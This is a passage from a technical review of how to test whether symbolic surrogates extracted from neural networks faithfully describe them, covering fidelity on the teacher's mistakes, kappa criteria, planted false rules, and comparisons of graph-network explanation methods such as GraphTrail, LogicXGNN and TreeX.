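If "generalises" means exact agreement on every possible input, the claim is close to true by definition, since any model that always agrees with the process computes the same function. If it means predicting new cases well, the claim is too strong. Cranmer and colleagues' formula has an average error of 0.08 on the halos used to fit it, so it is unlikely to be the exact law, yet it lost little accuracy on denser halos. SymTorch's formulas for the Lorenz system also generalised better than their network without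 being the true equations. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge a similar case, a network called GraIL that handles new entities, but only approximately.

Networks that extrapolate raise a further difficulty. Rocha and colleagues reply that these networks succeed because a designer gave them the right structure. This is plausible for the second-order networks, since Mali and colleagues prove that one with n + 1 units can reproduce any automaton with n states. But if researchers infer that a network has the right structure only from its success, no network could count against the claim.

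Extracted automata can partly reveal a network's structure before anyone tests it on long strings. Merrill and Tsilivis found correct automata in networks that generalised, as the claim predicts. Wang and colleagues also found correct automata in networks that failed on long strings. The states of those networks already formed the right clusters, and the automata did better because they moved between the clusters without drifting. This supports the emphasis on exactness, since approximately the right structure was not enough.

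Rocha and colleagues say that their claim is not a theorem, and they list results that would refute it. One is a fitted network that exactly matches a process not made of straight lines, even on test cases chosen to make the network fail. A network that was right on 99% of unfamiliar cases would not refute the claim. But most users with a yes-or-no target don't need an exact match. Turning the network's numerical output into "yes" or "no" removes small errors, so an inexact network can still give the right answer.

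They also limit their prediction of ever-growing errors to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, the rescaling of internal signals that most large networks use. For other networks, they cite Kang and colleagues, who found that predictions tend towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. Rocha and colleagues consider such predictions more dangerous than extreme ones because they look less suspicious.

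### Control policies written as programs

Control policies, which choose a machine's actions based on what it senses, provide another test of whether rules generalise better. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes using a trained neural driver to guide a search for short programs that drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. The search also needed a program template, without which it couldn't reliably find a program that completed a lap. A follow-up, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), measures transfer by training programs on one track and testing them on others.

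According to Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and Zilles (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, the common conclusion from such work is that programs generalise better than neural policies to unfamiliar problems. They re-examined the experiments of four papers and found that neural policies could generalise just as well after simple changes to their training. They used simpler networks, gave them the same sparse observations as the programs, and changed the rewards to allow more cautious behaviour, such as driving slowly.

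These changes suggest that the original comparisons mixed the effect of the policy's form with the effects of other differences. TORCS offers up to 89 sensor readings, and a policy that uses only a few of them has less opportunity to rely on a peculiarity of the training track. Restricting a network's inputs has the same effect as leaving the pensioner's card out of the pool's rule language. Differences in speed can also distort the comparison. A network rewarded for fast laps may take bends at a speed that is safe only on the training track. If the search finds only a slower program, that program may finish on a new track simply because it is slower.

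The results also count against a broad reading of Rocha and colleagues' claim. There is no single correct way to drive a lap, and a policy can finish one despite being imprecise at every bend. Success on a new track is therefore weak evidence that a policy, neural or programmatic, contains a true rule.

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that current benchmarks are too easy to reveal any advantage programs have. They propose tasks that require constructs such as a stack, a memory that can grow and returns the most recently stored item first. For example, a program with a stack can check brackets nested to any depth that fits in memory, whereas an automaton with a fixed number of states can handle only a limited depth. A recurrent network with limited precision faces a similar restriction. Changing the rewards or simplifying the network would not provide the missing stack.

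### When the rule is wrong

A symbolic rule can fit the training data closely and still be badly wrong outside it. For example, the formula x − x³/6 differs from sin(x) by less than 0.01 between −1 and 1, but at x = 10 it gives −157, while the true value is about −0.5. A straight line that continued the sine's slope from x = 1 would give about 6 at x = 10, which is also wrong but much closer.

Errors in a yes-or-no rule can become more common as strings get longer, even though each error stays the same size. Suppose one wrong transition sends an automaton into a state that rejects everything afterwards, and each symbol of an acceptable string has a 1% chance of triggering it. The automaton then wrongly rejects 14% of acceptable strings with 15 symbols and 87% of those with 200, so it would look fairly accurate if tested only on short strings.

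The training data may give little warning that a formula is wrong. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine from their list of allowed operations, the search returned a wrong formula without flagging a problem. This formula led the next candidate by 64 units on a score that balances fit against complexity, where a lead of 27 was enough to count as decisive. Its remaining error on the training data, about 0.02, did indicate a problem because it was far above the noise. With noisier labels, an error of that size could have gone unnoticed.

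A teacher can also pass on the wrong rule. The transformer that learned "A and B" instead of "A equals B" would have done this, and a surrogate's close agreement with such a teacher would not reveal the error.

Rocha and colleagues argue that a wrong rule is at least easier to diagnose, because it is wrong in the same way everywhere and people can read it. Someone who knows that a quantity stays between −1 and 1 can reject a formula containing x³ without more data. Someone who doesn't know this needs a correct answer from outside the training range, but one may be enough. For example, one measurement at x = 10 would rule out x − x³/6.

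## How to tell a faithful surrogate from one that fits the labels

In the invented test with 1,000 cases, the teacher was wrong on 80. The surrogate repeated only 30 of those mistakes and gave the correct answer on the other 50. It still looks faithful overall because it gave the same answer as the teacher in 94% of all cases.

Agreement on the 920 cases that the teacher got right is weak evidence of imitation, because the teacher's answer there is also the correct one. Someone who knew the true rule and had never seen the teacher would match it on all 920, a fidelity of 92%, and the surrogate does only two points better. Copying the teacher and applying the true rule give different answers only where the teacher is wrong, so a test of faithfulness has to find or create such cases.

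### Agreement on the teacher's mistakes

The most direct test is to report agreement separately for the cases the teacher gets right and the cases it gets wrong. In the invented example these figures are 98.9% and 37.5%. Many studies publish only overall figures, but one can still work out limits from them. A surrogate can at best match the teacher on every case the teacher gets right, so any fidelity above the teacher's accuracy must come from repeated mistakes:

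share of the teacher's mistakes repeated ≥ (fidelity − teacher's accuracy) / (1 − teacher's accuracy)

For the invented surrogate, this gives at least 2/8, or 25%. The surrogate's own accuracy provides another check. Cases that both models get right count towards both its fidelity and its accuracy, so they cancel:

fidelity − surrogate's accuracy = (share of cases where it repeats a mistake) − (share where it corrects one)

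Here that is 94% − 96% = 3% − 5%. A surrogate that agrees with the labels more often than with its teacher corrects more of the teacher's mistakes than it repeats.

Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) report results that pass this test in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*. Their teacher, a simple graph network (one that works on items joined by links), predicts a scientific paper's subject from its words and those of papers up to two citations away. They fitted a decision tree to the network's answers, not to the labels, and called the method AXSGC. They compared it with LogicXGNN, from *Extracting Interpretable Logic Rules from Graph Neural Networks* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The last column of the table applies the first formula to their figures for two collections of papers.

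| Collection | Network's accuracy | Method | Fidelity | Mistakes repeated (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 74.4% | AXSGC | 90.7% | 64% |
| Cora | 74.4% | LogicXGNN | 78.6% | 16% |
| Citeseer | 61.7% | AXSGC | 83.5% | 57% |
| Citeseer | 61.7% | LogicXGNN | 76.6% | 39% |

A perfectly accurate set of rules would have a fidelity of only 74.4% on Cora, so the AXSGC rules must be following the network. However, for each paper, Cavalcante and Rocha first compute a minimal set of words that is enough to fix the network's prediction. A condition in their rules is true only if a word belongs to that set. The set depends on the subject that the network predicted, so the conditions already contain information about the answer the rules have to reproduce. The rules also can't be applied to a new paper without first running the network on it. The high agreement therefore doesn't show how well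 a stand-alone surrogate would do.

The split can also mislead when the teacher is accurate, because the percentage is then based on only a few mistakes, as with the 13 errors in the car data from *NN2Rules*. Wrong labels can make correct predictions count as mistakes. If a clerk at the pool recorded a payment that never happened, and both the network and the tree correctly predict free entry, the tree is counted as repeating the network's mistake.

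### Agreement beyond what the labels explain

As with the jet classifiers, two models can make the same mistake without either having copied the other, because the case is hard or because both learned from the same wrong labels. The label-trained baseline, used earlier to test whether accuracy required a teacher, can also serve as a control for fidelity. Because it is trained without the teacher, its rate of agreement with the teacher shows how much agreement to expect without imitation, and only the surrogate's agreement beyond that rate should be attributed to imitation. If a baseline for the invented example repeated 25 of the teacher's 80 mistakes, the surrogate's 30 would be little evidence that it had learned anything about the teacher.

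A study of a very different kind of surrogate shows how high this coincidental agreement can be. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined three networks that take a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. For one of them, TabICLv2, they proposed a simple rule that averages the network's internal representations of the labelled rows in each class and assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average.

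Over 49 datasets, this rule agreed with TabICLv2 on 92.2% of cases. TabPFNv2, a separate network of different design, agreed with TabICLv2 on 93.4%, though nobody had fitted it to TabICLv2. Since TabICLv2 was 86.4% accurate on average, the formula above implies that TabPFNv2 repeated at least half of TabICLv2's mistakes. Even a method that copies the labels of the nearest rows in the raw data agreed with TabICLv2 on 81.7%. A fidelity of 92% is therefore weaker evidence of faithful imitation than it seems, and Biloš and colleagues rely on further tests.

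The control works only if the search for label-trained rules is careful, because a careless search lowers the baseline's agreement with the teacher and makes the surrogate look more faithful. A small excess over the baseline is also hard to interpret if the teacher has nearly learned the target. The surrogate and the baseline may then both find the true rule, so the excess is close to zero even though the surrogate describes the teacher well. In this case, the researcher needs a teacher that is wrong in a known way to tell whether the surrogate matches the teacher or only fits the labels.

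### Planting a false rule

The researcher can make such a teacher by retraining it on labels that follow a false rule. In the sixteen-case example, the target is "A and B", so the researcher could retrain the network on labels that follow "A and C" and repeat the extraction. If the surrogate describes the network, it should change to "A and C". If it is still "A and B", that rule must have come from somewhere other than the network.

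If a method also uses the labels during extraction, as Towell and Shavlik's MofN does, the researcher has to give it the original labels, not the planted ones. Otherwise a method that ignored the teacher would also return "A and C" and pass the test.

The researcher should first check that the network has learned the planted rule and that the rule language can express it. If the rules in the pool can't specify a single weekday, no surrogate built from them can fully match a network trained to charge pensioners on Mondays.

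Passing the test is also limited evidence, because a planted rule that covers many cases is the easiest kind of mistake to copy. If the researcher trains the network to be wrong only on the input 1100, the closest of the eleven rules is still "A and B", so the same method would copy the large planted fault and miss the small one. A good test plants faults of several sizes, including some as small as those an auditor hopes to find. Liu and Yang did something similar when they altered their clinical models directly, which guaranteed that the faults were present. Any such test evaluates the extraction method, so the surrogate of the original network still needs its own check.

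### Searching for disagreements

Another way to create informative cases is to search for inputs on which teacher and surrogate differ, as Weiss and colleagues did with their recurrent networks. One such input proves that the models are not equivalent, but it does not show how often they differ. Fidelity also can't be estimated from the share of disagreements among the inputs the search selects, because the search looks for disagreements.

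Finding no disagreement is weaker evidence than finding one. If two models differ on 1% of cases, a random sample of 300 still has about a 5% chance of including no disagreement. So 300 agreements in a row make a disagreement rate above 1% unlikely, but only for cases drawn from the same source. The network that accepted "aca11" had made no errors on 2,000 test strings.

For some models, a calculation can replace the search. The network that Cavalcante and Rocha studied scores each subject by adding up fixed contributions from words. They can check whether a set of words is enough to fix a prediction by calculating the worst case, in which every other word supporting the predicted subject is missing and every other word against it is present. If the predicted subject still scores at least as high as every rival, no combination of the other words can put a rival ahead.

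This guarantee covers one paper at a time. On Cora, half of the papers needed a set of at least 32 pairs of a word and a paper containing it, and one needed 2,426 pairs. The tree that summarises these sets as general rules has no such guarantee, so its fidelity still has to be tested.

A search can also produce inputs that will never occur, such as a visitor aged 400. A pool manager can ignore these inputs, but anyone claiming that two models are equivalent has to account for them.

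### Fidelity outside the training data

A surrogate that matches its teacher in every test on familiar inputs may still differ from it on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets, simplified the networks' internal representations, and compared the simplified versions with the originals. The simplified versions often matched the originals closely on familiar kinds of input but less closely on new ones. Sometimes the original generalised and the simplified version failed, but sometimes the simplified version generalised better.

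Eshbaugh's surrogate for California house prices likewise matched its network much less closely in the poorest districts than in those he had trained on. A fidelity score computed only on the training range would not have shown this.

When a surrogate makes a series of decisions, its earlier outputs can lead it into situations unlike those it was fitted to. In *Staged Semantic Distillation*, Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a small network to the recorded behaviour of 200 trading agents in a simulated stock market. A language model controlled each agent, writing an analysis and then deciding whether to buy or sell. The small network matched 83.5% of the recorded decisions, averaged over buys and sells, when its history contained the language model's earlier outputs. The figure fell to 77.8% when the history contained the network's own outputs instead. The network is not a symbolic model,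 but a rule set that controls a robot or a car would face the same problem.

A surrogate with low fidelity on unfamiliar cases may be failing, or it may be right where the teacher is wrong, like the automata that kept working on strings of 200 symbols. The only way to tell is to check its outputs against the correct answers. If its accuracy stays high while its fidelity falls, it has probably captured the target rule but should not be used to describe the teacher on those cases. If both fall, it is a poor guide to both the rule and the teacher.

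### Interventions and the four criteria

The tests so far use only the teacher's inputs and outputs. If the surrogate is also meant to describe how the teacher works internally, the researcher can change the relevant part of the teacher and check whether its outputs change as predicted.

Biloš and colleagues did this for TabPFNv2 and for a third network, Mitra. In their surrogate for both, each labelled row counts as a vote for its own label, with a weight equal to the attention that row receives in a late layer of the network. When they made the attention in that layer of TabPFNv2 equal for every row, the network's accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about what one gets by always guessing the most common class. TabPFNv2's accuracy therefore depends on the attention that the surrogate uses.

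They call a surrogate faithful if it meets four criteria:

- Its graded outputs, the probabilities it gives each class, have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's.
- Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's.
- Its case-by-case agreement with the network reaches at least 0.8 on a measure called Cohen's kappa.
- It still matches the network after an intervention that leaves intact only the parts the surrogate names.

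Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 90% of the pool's visitors pay, two models that each predict payment for a random 90% of visitors agree by chance 82% of the time. A fidelity of 94% then gives a kappa of 0.67, which fails. If half of the visitors pay, chance agreement is 50%, and the same fidelity gives a kappa of 0.88, which passes.

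The table shows how the surrogates did, according to Biloš and colleagues.

| Network and surrogate | Correlation | Accuracy gap | Kappa | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, few classes: vote | Pass (0.93) | Pass (2 points) | Pass | Pass |
| TabPFNv2, ten classes: vote | Fail (0.71–0.76) | Borderline | Borderline | Pass |
| TabICLv2: nearest average | Pass | Pass (1 point) | Pass | Pass |
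| Mitra: vote | Pass (0.89) | Missed (4.5 points) | Pass | Pass |
| TabICLv2 predicting numbers: nearest average | Fail | Fail | Not applicable | Pass |

Biloš and colleagues judge TabPFNv2 more leniently than Mitra. Over all 49 datasets, the vote is 5.0 points less accurate than TabPFNv2, while Mitra's vote missed the limit with a gap of 4.5 points. TabPFNv2 passes only because the table separates the datasets with few classes from those with ten. Biloš and colleagues also count the individual datasets on which each rule qualifies, 40 of 49 for TabPFNv2 and 43 of 49 for TabICLv2, but they apply only the limits on correlation and accuracy.

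#### What the criteria can miss

When the teacher is good, the criteria on accuracy and kappa can't distinguish a surrogate that imitates it from one that matches the true rule. Suppose a teacher is 98% accurate on a task where half of the answers are "yes". The true rule, though not derived from the teacher, is only two points more accurate and has a kappa of 0.96 with the teacher, so it passes both criteria. With a weaker teacher, the limit on the accuracy gap excludes any surrogate that is more than three points more accurate than the teacher. Under these criteria, then, no surrogate can be both faithful and much better than its teacher, which fits Zhou's separation of the two goals.

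Correlation ignores scale. If a network gives probabilities of 90% and 10% for two cases and its surrogate gives 55% and 45%, their correlation is perfect. This happened to some degree with TabICLv2, where the nearest-average rule reproduced the network's choice of class but not its confidence. The network's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 4 points on average, while the rule's differed by 46.

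The evidence for the last criterion is also weaker than the criterion requires. Everything except the named parts is supposed to be disabled, to test whether those parts are enough. Making the attention uniform in the layer that the vote uses shows only that this part is necessary. For TabICLv2, the listed evidence is that the vote, which is the surrogate for the other networks, fails when applied to it. That comparison shows that one rule fits better than another, but it involves no change to the network.

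A large drop in accuracy after disabling part of a network doesn't prove that the part performed the computation the surrogate attributes to it. When Biloš and colleagues disabled part of TabPFNv2's first block, a simple classifier reading the network's later states lost 37.6 points of accuracy. A newly trained classifier could still recover the classes better than chance, so some of the information had survived in a form that later layers had not been trained to use.

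A good surrogate should also predict where its teacher will fail. If TabICLv2 classifies by distance, replacing every value with its rank in the column should lower its accuracy, because ranks keep the order of values but not the distances between them. TabICLv2 lost 10.1 points of accuracy and TabPFNv2 lost 8.0. Mitra, which already converts its inputs in a similar way, lost 0.4. Flipping the labels of the rows closest to all the others lowered all three networks' accuracy by between 2.8 and 3.7 points, so that test can't show which of them votes and which compares averages.

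### Testing the rules that people read

Some surrogates use a formula that refers to concepts inside the network, and a separate step translates these concepts into something a person can understand. A researcher can measure fidelity before or after the translation, and the results may be very different.

LogicXGNN and an earlier method, GraphTrail, both explain graph networks, such as those that classify molecules from their atoms and bonds. GraphTrail builds a logical formula over internal concepts and shows each concept as a small piece of a molecule, or subgraph. Its published fidelity was calculated using the concepts. In a later version of their paper, Geng and colleagues instead measured the fidelity of the final explanation. They checked whether a new molecule contains each displayed subgraph, evaluated the rules on that basis, and compared the result with the network's prediction.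 They counted a case as a disagreement if the rules for no class or for several classes applied.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | GraphTrail: concepts | GraphTrail: final rules | LogicXGNN: final rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes (artificial) | 80.5% | 84.7% | 79.8% | 82.7% |
| BBBP (molecules) | 80.9% | 97.2% | 50.0% | 85.3% |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 78.7% | 73.9% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
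| NCI1 (molecules) | 70.6% | 68.7% | 60.0% | 73.8% |
| IMDB (film actors) | 74.5% | 66.7% | 35.4% | 74.2% |

On BBBP, a dataset for predicting whether a molecule can enter the brain from the blood, GraphTrail's fidelity falls from 97.2% to 50.0%. The measure gives both classes equal weight, so a rule set that always gave the same answer would also score 50%. None of the subgraphs that GraphTrail displayed for this dataset were valid. Geng and colleagues traced the fault to a function in its code that matches atoms to positions by their order in a list. This matching can put a hydrogen atom in the middle of a ring, which is chemically impossible. A comment in the code marks the step as incorrect.

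BBBP is a better example than the one used to make the same point in the introduction to the later version, in which GraphTrail has a fidelity of 66% and no valid subgraphs. The tables in the same paper don't support this. For Mutagenicity, they show a fidelity of 73.9% for the concepts and 65.9% for the final rules, and 61.9% of the subgraphs are valid.

Measuring the final explanation is the right choice, since that is what a person will use. If the pool's tree refers to "ticket type 3" and the legend translates this wrongly, a manager who follows the legend applies a different tree. But the comparison somewhat favours LogicXGNN. GraphTrail's concepts count as present only if an exact subgraph appears, whereas LogicXGNN's may also count if a learned rule about the atoms holds. Geng and colleagues also report the best result over several tree depths.

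#### Recovering a planted rule at 82.67%

BAMultiShapes is a dataset with a planted rule. Its graphs are random graphs with added shapes such as houses, grids and wheels, and a graph belongs to one class if it contains certain pairs of these shapes. LogicXGNN recovered this rule, although its fidelity to the network was only 82.67%.

These facts are consistent because the network's accuracy was 80.5%. The exact planted rule would agree with the network on about 80.5% of graphs, so a surrogate that recovers this rule must have a fidelity of about that size. The class weights make this comparison approximate. Recovering the planted rule is therefore good evidence that the surrogate's rules are true, and some evidence that they don't fully describe the network, which is wrong on about a fifth of graphs.

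Two other kinds of network were the least useful in the study, with an accuracy of only 47.5% on the same dataset, but LogicXGNN's fidelity to them was the highest, at 100%. An accuracy below one half on a two-class task suggests that these networks gave every graph the same answer, which a one-line rule can reproduce perfectly.

LogicXGNN's fidelity on the other four datasets is also close to the network's accuracy, which is the fidelity that perfectly accurate rules would have. It ranges from 0.3 points below that accuracy to 4.4 above. But the rules were right on only 78.1% of molecules in BBBP and 63.6% in NCI1, while their fidelity was 85.3% and 73.8%, so they agreed with the network more often than with the labels. By the second formula above, they must have repeated at least a third of the network's mistakes on each dataset, and more than they corrected.

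#### Learning only from correct predictions

LogicXGNN fits a decision tree to a table showing which concepts are present in each training graph that the network classified correctly. Leaving out the misclassified graphs makes it harder for the rules to learn the network's mistakes. For the remaining graphs, the network's answer and the label are identical, so the tree would be the same whichever it was fitted to.

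Suppose the pool manager's colleague did the same. The network charges 67-year-olds on Mondays, but the records show free entry, so the colleague deletes these visits as mistakes. The remaining records fit "over 65, on any weekday" and "over 65, on any weekday except Monday" equally well, and a preference for short rules selects the first, which is true. The surrogate lacks the network's Monday exception because it was fitted without those visits, even if its rule language could express the exception.

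The same step can remove errors from the labels. If the network has not memorised a wrong label, it will often predict the correct answer, and the method then drops that record. This helps accuracy, but the method also drops the records that the network gets wrong, so the surrogate can repeat the network's mistakes only indirectly, by relying on the same internal features or by generalising in the same wrong way. Planting a false rule in the network would show whether a surrogate is faithful or only fits the labels. If the researcher kept the original labels, LogicXGNN would discard every case on which the planted rule was wrong, and the remaining cases would fit the false rule and the true one equally well.

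There is only thin evidence for the claim, in the 2025 version of the paper, that the rules can outperform the networks. On BBBP the rules scored 81.37% on the test molecules and the network 81.13%, a difference of one molecule in about 408. On Mutagenicity the scores were 76.50% and 76.04%, a difference of about four molecules in 868. On a third dataset, of contacts between hospital staff, the network scored 1.7 points higher.

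On BBBP, the rules classified 87.4% of the training molecules correctly, against 81.2% for the network, so they corrected at least 32% of the network's training mistakes. Almost none of this advantage carried over to new molecules, as one would expect if the rules partly fit the labels, including chance patterns in them. In the later version, which used a stricter way of counting, the rules were about 3 points less accurate than the network on BBBP and 7 points less accurate on NCI1.

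### Reconstructing the raw outputs

When the teacher is right, its yes-or-no answer matches the label, so a surrogate that gives the same answer may have learned it from either. The probabilities behind the answers are more informative. Two models may both grant a pensioner free entry, one with a probability of 99% and the other with 55%. A surrogate that reproduces such differences in probability has learned something about the teacher that the labels don't contain.

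*Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to graph networks. Its method, TreeX, keeps most of the network unchanged and replaces one step. Normally the network combines its representations of all the atoms into a single representation of the molecule, and a final layer turns this into a raw score for each class. TreeX instead combines representations of the rules that apply to the molecule, each with its own weight, and passes the result to the same final layer. It learns the weights by minimising the squared difference between the new scores and the network's own.

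Lu and colleagues measure fidelity by converting the network's and the surrogate's scores to probabilities and subtracting half the sum of the absolute differences from 1. Average fidelity ranges from 75.5% on NCI1 to 97.2% on a simple artificial dataset. These figures need a baseline, because a surrogate that always gives each of two classes 50% would score 60% against a network that always gives its predicted class 90%. When Lu and colleagues removed the rules from TreeX and kept only the weighted concepts, it still scored 63.8% on NCI1, so the rules added about 12 points.

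On plain agreement of answers, TreeX and LogicXGNN are close:

| Dataset | TreeX | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 89.0% | 82.7% |
| Mutagenicity | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| NCI1 | 74.2% | 73.8% |

Lu and colleagues took LogicXGNN's figures from its own paper, which weights the classes and counts unclear cases as disagreements. TreeX always gives an answer and weights all cases equally, so small differences between the two methods' figures mean little. The similar totals also don't reflect the methods' different aims. LogicXGNN learns from cases where the network is right, while TreeX fits its weights to the network's scores even when those scores lead to a wrong answer.

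The TreeX paper also tests individual rules by removing them one at a time. Removing the most important rule for a graph lowered the score of the predicted class and raised the average score of the others. This shows what the rule does in TreeX's reconstruction of the network. The experiment did not change the original network, which contains no such rule, so it supports claims about the network only to the extent that the reconstruction is accurate. TreeX also reuses the network's internal representations and final layer, so some of its agreement with the network comes from these shared parts.

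### Teachers that change their answers

The definition of fidelity assumes that a teacher always gives the same answer to the same case. Language models often don't, because they choose their words partly at random. If a teacher answers "buy" with probability p on some case, two separate runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.8, two runs of the teacher agree 68% of the time. A surrogate could hardly be expected to match a single recorded run much more often than that.

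Niu and colleagues measured this ceiling for their trading agents. They reran the language model about 20 times on each of 1,998 recorded decisions. When they kept the agent's written analysis fixed, the new runs matched the recorded decision 93.7% of the time, averaged over buys and sells. When the model also had to write a new analysis, the match rate fell to 78.6%. The student matched the recorded decisions 91.0% of the time with the teacher's analysis and 72.5% with an analysis it generated itself. They divide the student's match rates by the language model's and report that the student reached 97.1% and 92.3% of the ceiling.

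Niu and colleagues point out that these ratios make the student look better than it is. A model that always predicts "buy" is right on half of the decisions on this scale, which is 53.4% and 63.6% of the ceiling in the two conditions. Subtracting 50 points from each agreement figure before dividing lowers the student's ratios to about 94% and 79%, so the gap between the conditions, which looked small, is large.

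A surrogate can also exceed the ceiling, giving a ratio above 100%. When p = 0.8, a surrogate that always outputs "buy" matches a random run of the teacher 80% of the time, while two runs of the teacher match each other 68% of the time. A ratio above 100% means that the surrogate gives the teacher's usual answer every time, not that it is more like the teacher than the teacher is.

Suppose a language model gives the right answer in 80% of its runs on every case. A surrogate that always returns the model's most common answer is right every time, so it beats a single run by 20 percentage points, regardless of the language its rules are written in. Running the model many times and taking the majority answer would give nearly the same gain. Before crediting the rules with correcting a model whose answers vary in this way, a researcher should compare the surrogate with that majority answer and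 count only the cases where the majority is wrong as the model's mistakes.
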